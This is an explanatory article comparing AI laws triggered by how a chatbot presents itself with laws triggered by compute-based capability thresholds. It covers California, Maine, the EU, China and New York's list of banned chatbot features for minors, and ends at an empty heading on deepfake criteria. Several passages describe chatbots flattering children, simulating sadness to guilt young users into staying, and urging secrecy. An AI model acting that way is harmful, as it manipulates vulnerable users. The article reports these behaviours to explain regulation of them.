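# Regulating AI by How It Presents Itself or by What It Can Do

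## What is the difference between regulating how an AI appears and regulating what it can do?

Governments began writing laws about artificial intelligence (AI) only in the past decade or so, and each law has to define which systems it covers. AI includes everything from spam filters to models that can find security flaws in software, so a law that applied to all of it would burden many systems that nobody is worried about. Legislators have narrowed the field in two main ways. Presentation-based rules apply because of how a system or its output appears to people, as when a chatbot passes for a human employee or a recording imitates a real singer. Capability-based rules apply because of what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Most capability-based rules rely on an indirect measure of ability, the amount of computation used to train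 the model, on the assumption that more computation generally yields a more capable model.

### Trigger, duty and duty-bearer

A rule of either kind has three parts. The trigger is the fact that brings a system, a company or an act under the law. The duty is what the law then requires, and the duty-bearer is the person or company that has to do it.

California's 2018 bot law illustrates the trigger, the duty and the duty-bearer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, for the purpose of deceiving them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Together, these conditions are the trigger. The duty is light, because anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot avoids liability. The duty-bearer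 is whoever uses the bot, whether an individual, a company or a government agency. Web hosts and internet service providers have no duty.

California's law on frontier models (the industry's term for the most advanced ones) has the same three parts with very different contents. According to the text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the trigger is training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the duty-bearer is the developer. The developer's duties are to publish a report with each new model and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing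 over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

It helps to keep the three parts separate because two laws can share a trigger but impose different duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it, used the same figure of 10^26 operations. It required companies to give the federal government information about their training plans, their security and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information. In 2026, Illinois adopted a trigger modeled on California's and added yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Someone who thinks the audits cost too much can object to that duty and still accept the trigger.

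Presentation-based rules vary in the same way. California has one law on companion chatbots, which can keep up a personal relationship with a user, and another on customer service chatbots. Both require disclosure if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. The companion law puts that duty on the chatbot's operator. The customer service law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), puts it on businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and forbids them to represent the chatbot as human. It also requires them to make a good faith effort to connect customers who ask with a human agent within 15 minutes, or to schedule an appointment. This last duty doesn't depend on how the chatbot presents itself, so it applies even if nobody mistakes the chatbot for a human.

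### Thresholds, proxies and their errors

Legislators often cannot measure the thing they worry about, so they use a proxy, something they can measure, in its place. They then set a threshold for the proxy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value. Other fields of law also use thresholds. US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra supervision from the Federal Reserve, and American businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties.

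The 2023 executive order defined the models it targeted by what they could do, but used computation as a proxy. The definition covered models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included substantially helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. Applying that definition would have meant testing every candidate model, so the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and used a threshold of 10^26 operations in the meantime. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The gap is a sign that the same amount of computation does not imply the same danger in every kind of model.

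Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training computation before training starts, while it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists and see the effects on the public only after release. A threshold based on computation therefore lets a company know early that a law will cover it, so it can prepare. But regulators can learn little from training computation about how people will distribute and use a model, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that it works best, if at all, as an easy first filter.

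Appearance is arguably a proxy too, since seeming human is not harmful in itself. The worry is that people who take a chatbot for a human will buy, vote or confide in ways they otherwise would not.

Any proxy with a sharp line produces two kinds of error, as a speed limit shows. Suppose the limit is 65 miles per hour. A careful driver doing 72 on a dry, empty highway breaks the law but endangers nobody. The limit is over-inclusive because it covers this harmless case. Another driver doing 60 in thick fog obeys the limit but may well kill someone. The limit is also under-inclusive because it misses this harmful case. Legislators accept both errors because police can measure speed and cannot easily measure dangerousness. They could instead require drivers to "drive with reasonable care," which lawyers call a standard, while a fixed limit is a rule. A standard fits individual cases better, but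 drivers have to guess what it requires and courts have to argue about it afterward.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, apply the distinction to computing power. They argue that a threshold could cover harmless climate models, which also need enormous computing power, and miss bots that spread misinformation using little. Careful drafting can exclude some of the harmless models. The 2023 order's interim wording covered "any model" above the threshold, whereas SB 53 covers only models that developers design for general use, so it would exclude a pure climate simulator. It is harder to avoid missing harmful systems that fall below the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in the future pose significant catastrophic risk and that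 new legislation may then be necessary.

Presentation-based rules also cover some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones. A disclosure rule for human-seeming chatbots applies to one that only gives a shop's correct opening hours, but it does little about a chatbot that says it is a machine and then gives dangerous medical advice.

### Appearance and ability vary independently

A legislature's choice of trigger matters partly because the systems that seem most human are often not the most capable. The classic example is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. It seemed human but could do very little. Its best-known version played a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what the user typed and turning them into a question or prompt. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about the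 family. It had no grasp of the subject, but some users confided in it anyway, which alarmed Weizenbaum. A similar program posing as a salesperson on a shopping site today could fall under California's 2018 law, which defines a bot as an automated online account whose activity is wholly or substantially not the result of a person. That definition applies regardless of ability, whereas a law triggered by a compute threshold would not cover the program because it uses far too little computing power.

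A coding agent is roughly the opposite case. It writes, runs and repairs software with little supervision, and the user mostly sees files and test results. Few people would mistake it for a colleague, yet the model behind it may be able to find and exploit security flaws, one of the abilities the 2023 order singled out. Companion chatbot laws generally won't cover it. Washington State's law, for example, excludes systems used only for customer service or productivity (National Law Review, *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026).

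A voice assistant that runs on a frontier model seems human and is highly capable, so either kind of rule could apply to it. A spam filter works out of sight and does one narrow job, so there is little reason for either kind of rule to cover it.

The coding agent and the voice assistant may run on the same underlying model. Ability comes largely from training, whereas appearance depends heavily on the product that a company builds around the model, including its voice, its name and the instructions about how to talk. A company can add a line of instructions to make its assistant announce that it is a machine, but it can't remove information about virology from the model that way. This partly explains why presentation-based rules tend to fall on the business that offers or uses the product, and capability-based rules on the developer that trained the model.

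### Two lines of law since 2018

American rules on how AI presents itself begin, for most purposes, with California's bot law, which the governor approved in September 2018 and which took effect in July 2019. Its drafters were concerned about the manipulation of shoppers and voters. *AB 410* (2025), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes this as the primary concern at the time and adds that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound on request, has since made bots far more common.

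Lawmakers then turned to chatbots that people talk to at length. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that it combines disclosure with safety protocols, such as connecting users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines, and that Oregon and Washington have passed companion laws that take effect in January 2027. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, with a twelfth law, in Hawaii, awaiting the governor's signature. California's customer service law followed in September 2026. Laws against cloned voices and deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made imitations of real people or events, belong to the same category.

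Regulation based on capability is newer and has had more early setbacks. President Trump revoked the federal order of October 2023 on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). By then the European Union had put a compute threshold of 10^25 operations into its AI Act, and California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, which included a threshold of $100 million in training costs. After the federal order was revoked, several states passed their own laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law for the largest models, which it defines by massive computing power and more than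 $500 million in annual revenue, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

The US government returned to the subject in June 2026, this time with a trigger based on what a model can do. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order in the Federal Register, directs agencies to build a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models." This designation creates almost no formal duties. Developers may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and the order disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement.

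### Other triggers, and mixtures

Rules can also depend on factors other than appearance and ability. Many depend on the sector of use, so an AI system falls under employment, credit or housing law because of the decision it helps to make. Some depend on company size, usually measured by revenue or number of employees, to spare small firms the paperwork. Others depend on the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

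Wang and colleagues would make use and consequences the normal basis for AI regulation. They would allow technical proxies such as computation only where other rules are demonstrably impractical, the benefits outweigh the harms, and the risk is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology itself. This seriously challenges compute thresholds, though Wang and colleagues accept that catastrophic or irreversible harm may call for intervention before anyone uses a model.

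Statutes combine different kinds of triggers. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and California's customer service law combines a test of appearance with a revenue threshold. California also has both presentation-based and capability-based laws in force, and the EU's AI Act includes both disclosure duties for chatbots and rules for the most capable models. Since legislatures are adopting both approaches, it is useful to ask what each contributes.

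## How does a law decide that an AI seems human?

A court cannot measure how human a chatbot seems, so every presentation-based law has to name a fact that a court or regulator can establish. Some laws depend on what the bot's user intended, others on what an ordinary person would believe, and New York's newest on a list of things a chatbot may not do with children. The key words of six laws show the range.

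| Law | Key words | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 (2018) | "intent to mislead" | What the bot's user meant to do |
| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | may mislead a reasonable consumer | What an ordinary customer could believe |
| California SB 243 (2025) | a reasonable person "would be misled" | What an ordinary user would believe |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | disclosure unless "obvious" | Whether the audience could have any real doubt |
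| China's measures (2026) | simulated personality, ongoing emotional interaction | What kind of service the provider offers |
| New York S9051B (2026) | "unsafe AI companion features" | What the chatbot does in conversation |

Small differences in wording decide which products a law covers. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. They have had many chances to do so, with nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

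### Intent to mislead

California's 2018 bot law, SB 1001, has the narrowest test of the six. It applies to someone who uses a bot only if they intend both to hide that it is a bot and to deceive people about what it tells them, in order to make a sale or influence a vote.

Suppose a shoe retailer calls its sales bot Emma and gives it a photograph of a smiling woman. That is decent evidence that the retailer intends to mislead customers about what Emma is. But if Emma describes the shoes accurately, nobody has deceived customers about the content of the conversation, and SB 1001 arguably doesn't apply. The law also leaves out bots that have nothing to do with shopping or voting. It would not cover a bot that poses as a lonely stranger to collect people's secrets, although other laws might.

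An intent test suited the problem California had in 2018, when people were running fake accounts on purpose. It suits current chatbots less well because they write fluently by default, so a company can leave thousands of users believing they are talking to a person without anyone at the company intending it.

### What a reasonable person would believe

Maine's 2025 law applies regardless of intent. It covers anyone who uses a chatbot or similar technology in trade with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human. The business must tell the consumer clearly and conspicuously that they are not, and failing to do so is an unfair trade practice. The state does not have to show that any customer was actually misled. In Maine, Emma would need a notice even if everything it said about the shoes was accurate. The law is limited to commerce,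 so it does not apply to a bot that campaigns for a candidate, which California's older law can cover.

California's SB 243 also applies a reasonable-person test, but only to chatbots that meet its definition of a companion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, such a chatbot gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs," can meet a user's social needs, has anthropomorphic features and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes in *State Spotlight* that the statute does not define social needs or anthropomorphic features. Whether the definition covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which people use for both spreadsheets and company, could therefore be argued either way.

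SB 243 exempts several kinds of product by purpose. It doesn't cover bots that a business uses only for customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that can discuss only the game, or simple voice-activated speakers that don't sustain a relationship with anyone.

For the chatbots that remain, the duty to disclose depends on whether a reasonable person "would" be misled, which is a higher bar than Maine's "may." If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the duty applies whether or not a reasonable person would be misled. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that the operator must tell the minor that they are interacting with AI, and remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing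 sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. It must show users of any age a notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

SB 243 also lets injured users sue. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) calls it the first chatbot law to do so expressly, with damages of $1,000 per violation as an alternative to actual damages. State authorities enforced the earlier chatbot laws.

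A weakness of any reasonable-person test is that its result changes with public expectations. If most people come to assume that a machine is answering in every chat window, a reasonable person will no longer be misled, and the duty to give notice will lapse. People who still don't know will then lose the notice they need. More convincing voices and faces make a reasonable person more likely to be misled, but a company that wants certainty will find it easier to disclose every time.

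### Disclosure unless the machine is obvious

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system (roughly, the company that develops it and offers it under its own name) to design it so that people who interact with it directly know that it is AI. This applies unless that is already obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect," or the law authorizes the system for detecting or prosecuting crime. The requirement still covers police systems that the public uses to report crimes.

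The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission explained how it reads each word in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). "Interaction" means a two-way exchange that is conversational or responsive, which excludes spam filters and recommender systems. The exchange must also be direct. If a human agent uses an AI tool to help draft replies to a customer, the customer is dealing with the human. But a chatbot's messages don't count as a human's just because an employee might step in.

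Article 50(1) does not cover exchanges between machines if their outputs are not meant to reach a person, or AI that operates in a closed physical setting, such as a robot on an electronics assembly line. An AI agent, which carries out tasks such as booking travel or negotiating contracts, is harder to classify because it may exchange data mostly with other software but then email a stranger. If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people, the Commission expects it to design the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

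The European Commission also expects an agent to disclose the person on whose behalf it is acting. An agent that writes to a plumber about a leaking tap would have to identify itself as AI and name the homeowner. This goes further than the wording of Article 50(1), which requires only that people be informed they are interacting with an AI system. A provider could contest the added requirement, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. The rule is still sensible, since the plumber probably cares more about who will pay than about whether an AI is writing the emails.

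The European Commission would read "obvious" very narrowly, limiting the exception to cases where an average member of the audience has almost no doubt that they are interacting with an AI. General awareness of chatbots does not count for much, because people who know about them can still fail to recognize one. The provider also has to consider everyone who is reasonably likely to use the system, not only its intended audience. It cannot rely on the exception if those users may include children, elderly people or people with cognitive disabilities to whom it is less obvious that they are interacting with an AI. Nearly every chatbot open to the public will therefore need a notice.

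The exempt cases in the guidelines are mostly tools for trained people, such as code review chatbots available only to professional developers, diagnostic aids for health professionals and internal assistants for staff who know what they are using. A character in a single-player video game can also be exempt. American companion laws generally do not cover coding agents. Article 50(1) does in principle, if the agents can interact with people, and they avoid the notice only if their audience is narrow enough.

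The EU's test is whether people might not realize that they are dealing with AI, so a product can need disclosure even if it doesn't seem human. One of the Commission's examples is a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first exchange will usually do. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a hidden watermark, a vague label such as "assistant" or a statement that the system "uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind most chatbots). Some settings, such as health and financial advice, services that children use, and AI companions to which users may become attached, are likely to need periodic reminders as well. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks what it is or seems confused about it.

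Article 50(1) only requires companies to make sure users are told they are dealing with an AI. A companion service that keeps reminding users of this can comply however attached to it they become, though EU consumer law or the Act's ban on certain manipulative practices might still apply. Articles 50(2) and 50(4) cover hidden marks in AI output and labels on deepfakes. A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

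### A simulated personality and an emotional relationship

China's measures on "human-like interaction services" apply to services that simulate a person's personality traits, thought patterns and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction to the public in China, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). AI companions and virtual partners are the main examples. Five government bodies published the measures in April 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15.

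The Chinese measures cover a service only if it provides emotional interaction as well as a human manner. They expressly exclude customer service, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, educational services and scientific research where these involve no ongoing emotional interaction. Such a customer service bot is excluded even if everyone takes it for a human, though China's broader rules on generative AI and labeling may still apply to it. Whether people mistake an AI for a human is central to the laws in Maine and California, but it does not affect what the Chinese measures cover.

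Providers must tell users that they are interacting with AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display pop-up reminders that the content is AI-generated. After every two consecutive hours of use, it must also remind the user how long they have been on the service. Providers must not induce emotional dependency, cater excessively to users or design a service to replace real social contact. If a user asks to leave, the provider must end the session promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. If the provider detects an intent to commit suicide or self-harm, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

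The rules for minors are stricter. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or family members. They need a guardian's consent to offer any other human-like interaction service to children under 14. They must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and reminders that the relationship is not real. Parents must be able to block particular characters and see summaries of use.

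A provider must file a safety assessment with its provincial cyberspace administration before it launches a service, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The fines are low for the industry. Latham & Watkins put them at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) in serious cases, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers someone's life or health and has harmful consequences. A large company would worry more about the authorities' power to suspend new registrations or shut the service down.

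### The American companion laws

By September 2026, twelve US states had companion chatbot laws, and most combine a definition like SB 243's with a set of duties. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares all twelve. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect during 2027.

Most of the twelve state laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation through text, audio or video. A general assistant is therefore much more likely to fall under the law in Iowa than in a state that requires an ongoing relationship. All of the twelve states except Hawaii exempt chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions.

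All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI, though they differ on when and how often. They also require a protocol for detecting users who express suicidal thoughts and referring them to help. Under Oregon's law, if a user keeps expressing such thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the chatbot must intervene further, in a way the provider bases on clinical best practices.

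Ten of the twelve states add duties for minors, such as blocking sexually explicit content and limiting features that reward children for staying. These duties usually apply when the provider knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor. Colorado also requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, as Georgia does in some cases. Connecticut's law depends on which harmful interactions a chatbot is foreseeably "capable of," so it regulates companions partly by what they can do.

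Some states have also begun to regulate how chatbots imitate friendship. Washington's law prohibits chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. For minors, it also restricts "manipulative engagement techniques." IAPP's *A view from DC* lists among these imitating a romantic partner and soliciting gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* describes this as a shift from the first chatbot laws, which focused on disclosure and basic safety protocols.

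### New York's twelve features

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead*, it defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks emotional questions without prompting, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A company may offer such a system if it reminds users that they are talking to AI and has a protocol for users at risk of suicide.

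Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, S9051B, on October 28, 2026. It treats unprompted emotional questions and the use of remembered personal information as unsafe for minors. The text of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits giving minors any design feature that, at any point in an interaction, does one of twelve things:

- (a) suggests that the chatbot is a human person or character, is alive, or has human emotions;
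- (b) states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- (c) presents something as the chatbot's personal opinion, or makes an emotional appeal, even if the user asked for it;
- (d) flatters the user or is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or praises the user to please them;
- (e) brings up the user's emotions without prompting, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
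- (f) uses health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session;
- (g) deceives minors about the fact that the chatbot is a machine without feelings;
- (h) simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
- (i) endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
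- (j) encourages the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people, or avoid seeking help from professionals or suitable adults;
- (k) puts user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails;
- (l) produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

The items up to (h) mostly concern how the chatbot presents itself. The last four would be harmful even if the chatbot seemed nothing like a person, so the statute treats human-like behavior as one of several dangers.

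Item (g) also changes whose judgment counts. The New York statute treats an output as deceptive if it has a tendency to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors," so the state's attorney general can point to the most gullible child. A court applying SB 243 instead considers a reasonable person, and a provider following the Commission's guidelines considers an average member of its audience.

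The law covers far more than companion apps. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs," which describes nearly every modern chatbot. An earlier print of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A*, used the same core definition for the broader-sounding term "advanced chatbot."

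There are three exemptions. Two cover chatbots offered solely for customer service, or solely for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, and can apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. That condition is hard to meet, because a product built on a general-purpose model can usually discuss almost anything unless the company blocks it. The third exemption covers systems that a business uses internally and does not have that condition.

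An operator may offer the twelve features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Until the attorney general issues rules, a user's own statement about age counts only if the user claims to be under 18. Operators must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Users get the version for children until they pass a check.

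Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to pay damages, give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data along with any algorithm trained on it. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the text has no provision for lawsuits by users, which California's SB 243 allows.

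The version that became law is print B, which the Senate lists as chapter 368. Its text gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date, as does *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave June 1, 2027 instead, and noted that the governor had attached an approval memorandum to the bill. New York governors often use these memoranda to record amendments that the legislature has agreed to pass later, so the date or the wording could still change.

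### Reasonable measures or prohibited outputs

California also strengthened its protections for children in 2026, but by a different method. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on September 10. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. California and New York are similar on this point.

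They differ on what a company has to achieve. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), SB 1119 generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behavior, along with risk assessments and independent audits. A California Legislature committee analysis of an earlier version gives an idea of the process, listing documented steps to reduce each risk the assessment finds, a published child safety policy, and default settings that only a parent can change. If a company has done this work and its chatbot still says something harmful to a child, the company can defend itself by showing what it did to prevent it.

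New York's text has no such defense, because the prohibition covers what the chatbot's features do "at any point" in an interaction. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether one unexpected output could make an operator liable. The statute prohibits "design features" that generate the listed outputs, so an operator could argue that a single odd sentence is an accident and not a feature. But language models produce varied outputs by design, and if a chatbot flatters a child once in a thousand conversations, it is hard to say whether flattery is one of its features. No court has considered the question yet.

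A rule on outputs is easier for the public to check. Outsiders can read a transcript and see whether a chatbot claimed to have feelings, but they usually cannot see whether a company's testing was reasonable. However, the rule has to describe the bad outputs accurately in advance, and ordinary conversation makes that difficult.

### A homework assistant under the six laws

A hypothetical homework assistant called Pip illustrates the differences. A company builds Pip on a general-purpose model and sells it to families by subscription. A 13-year-old uses it in the evenings. On Monday, during a biology worksheet on the immune system, she mentions that she has a peanut allergy and feels awkward about it at school. Pip answers, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." On Tuesday, she asks for help with a recipe for a bake sale, and Pip warns her that one of the ingredients contains peanuts. Both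 responses are based on examples that Brinsa reports from the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of New York's law.

SB 1001 would not apply, because the company has not tried to pass Pip off as a person, and Pip is neither selling anything nor influencing a vote.

Under Maine's law, whether Pip needs a notice depends on how the company presents it. If the app shows a robot and the word AI, no reasonable consumer would take Pip for a human. If the company renames it Ms. Rivera and adds a photograph of a teacher, Pip needs a notice. The praise and the allergy warning matter only to the extent that they make Pip seem human.

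SB 243 gives Pip's praise and memory more weight. The praise suggests anthropomorphic features, and the memory helps Pip sustain a relationship across conversations, so both are evidence that Pip is a companion chatbot. If it is, and the company knows that the girl is a minor, the company must tell her that Pip is AI and remind her every three hours, but Pip may still praise her and remember her allergy.

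In the EU, the company would have to tell the child at the start, in language she understands, that Pip is AI. It would struggle to argue that this is already obvious, because children use the product. Pip would also have to say that it is AI if she asked or seemed confused. Article 50(1) does not restrict Pip's use of praise or memory either.

China's measures exclude educational services that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction, and one kind remark probably doesn't count as that. If the company gave Pip a personality and encouraged the girl to confide in it every night, the measures could apply to Pip. Because she is under 14, the company would then need a guardian's consent and could not present Pip as her big brother.

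New York's law is the only one of the six that could prohibit both things Pip did. Pip falls within the definition, and the statute has no exemption for education. The company might argue that Pip offers research assistance, but Pip has just discussed a child's feelings about school, so it can plainly respond on other topics. The Future of Privacy Forum's example, as Brinsa gives it, leaves open whether "I'm proud of you" is encouragement or prohibited flattery. Item (a) looks like a more direct problem, since Pip has suggested that it feels pride, which is a human emotion. "It took courage to mention that" would be safer, though it too could count as flattery.

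The allergy warning falls under item (f) because Pip used health information that the girl had provided in an earlier session. Even if she had come back after ten minutes, the twelve-hour limit would not help if her return counted as a new session. The statute does not define "session", and it has no exception for safety.

The company could work around the problem. Pip could ask about allergies whenever food comes up, or warn every user about peanuts. Item (f) covers only information acquired "from the user," so the company could perhaps let a parent enter the allergy in the account settings. These fixes would work in this case, but a designer has to think of each one beforehand, and memory is supposed to save the child from having to repeat herself.

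### The argument over breadth

Business groups made this kind of objection before the bill passed. The Business Council's May memo, *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), argued that the definitions were too broad and would cover educational, research and general-purpose tools. It predicted that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology. The memo addressed an earlier version of the bill, but the final law kept the core definition, so most of the argument about scope still applies. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the final law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants, according to Brinsa. It also raises free-speech concerns.

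The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, is less hostile but sees a similar difficulty. Its analyst Justine Gluck told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, which she said raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

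The law's supporters emphasize the harm that chatbots can do to children. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill, developed it with the attorney general's office and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, describes it as regulating "advanced chatbots used by children," a wider category than companion apps. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo cites chatbots that simulate sadness when young users try to leave, to guilt them into staying. Hochul complained about chatbots that encourage self-harm or are "pretending to be their friend or more."

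There is some evidence that young people also confide in general-purpose chatbots. Yanes cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to AI chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The question listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI, and only Character.AI is mainly a companion service. A law limited to products marketed as companions would leave out much of that use.

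This makes the breadth of New York's definition easier to defend than the breadth of its list. If a child may confide in any chatbot, it is reasonable for the law to cover any chatbot. But that doesn't justify preventing a homework assistant from using an allergy a student mentioned yesterday, or making it illegal for the assistant to answer "I prefer the second one" when the student asks which of two opening paragraphs is better. Whether the law becomes an effective ban, as the Business Council predicts, also depends on how companies respond. The law allows them to offer minors a plain chatbot with no feelings, opinions or personal memory, but some may decide that it is cheaper to block minors.

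The attorney general's rules could settle part of this, for example by defining a session or what counts as flattery. They may not be able to create an exception for safety warnings, since the statute's wording covers the allergy case fairly plainly, so the legislature may have to add one.

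## How do laws on cloned voices, impersonation and deepfakes work?

Laws on voice cloning, impersonation and deepfakes mostly apply when someone imitates a particular person or organization, such as a singer or a tax office, or fakes a particular event, such as an explosion. Chatbot disclosure laws apply when a machine might pass for a human, even if it imitates no one in particular.

A cloned voice or deepfake can wrong both the person it deceives and the person it imitates. If a fraudster phones the accounts department in a chief executive's cloned voice, the fraudster deceives the employee who sends the money and misuses the executive's voice. A notice that the voice is artificial would protect the employee, but a similar notice would not help a student whose classmates share a nude image of her that they all know is fake. Some laws therefore require labels or forbid deception, while others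 forbid the imitation itself, even if it is labeled.

| Law | Trigger | What it requires or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Using AI professionally to make a deepfake | A label people can see or hear |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Offering a system that generates or alters images, audio, video or text | Hidden marks that software can detect |
| China's labeling measures (2025) | Generating AI content or spreading it online | Visible labels, hidden marks and checks by platforms |
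| US FCC ruling (2024) | An artificial voice in a phone call | Consent from the person called |
| US FTC impersonation rule (2024) | Falsely posing as a business or government body | A ban |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Publishing intimate images, real or faked, without consent | Criminal penalties, and removal within 48 hours of a request |
| EU nudification ban (2026) | Offering or using a system that makes realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without consent | A ban that depends on purpose and safeguards |
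| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | Unauthorized use of a person's voice or likeness | Liability to the person imitated |

### The EU's four criteria for a deepfake

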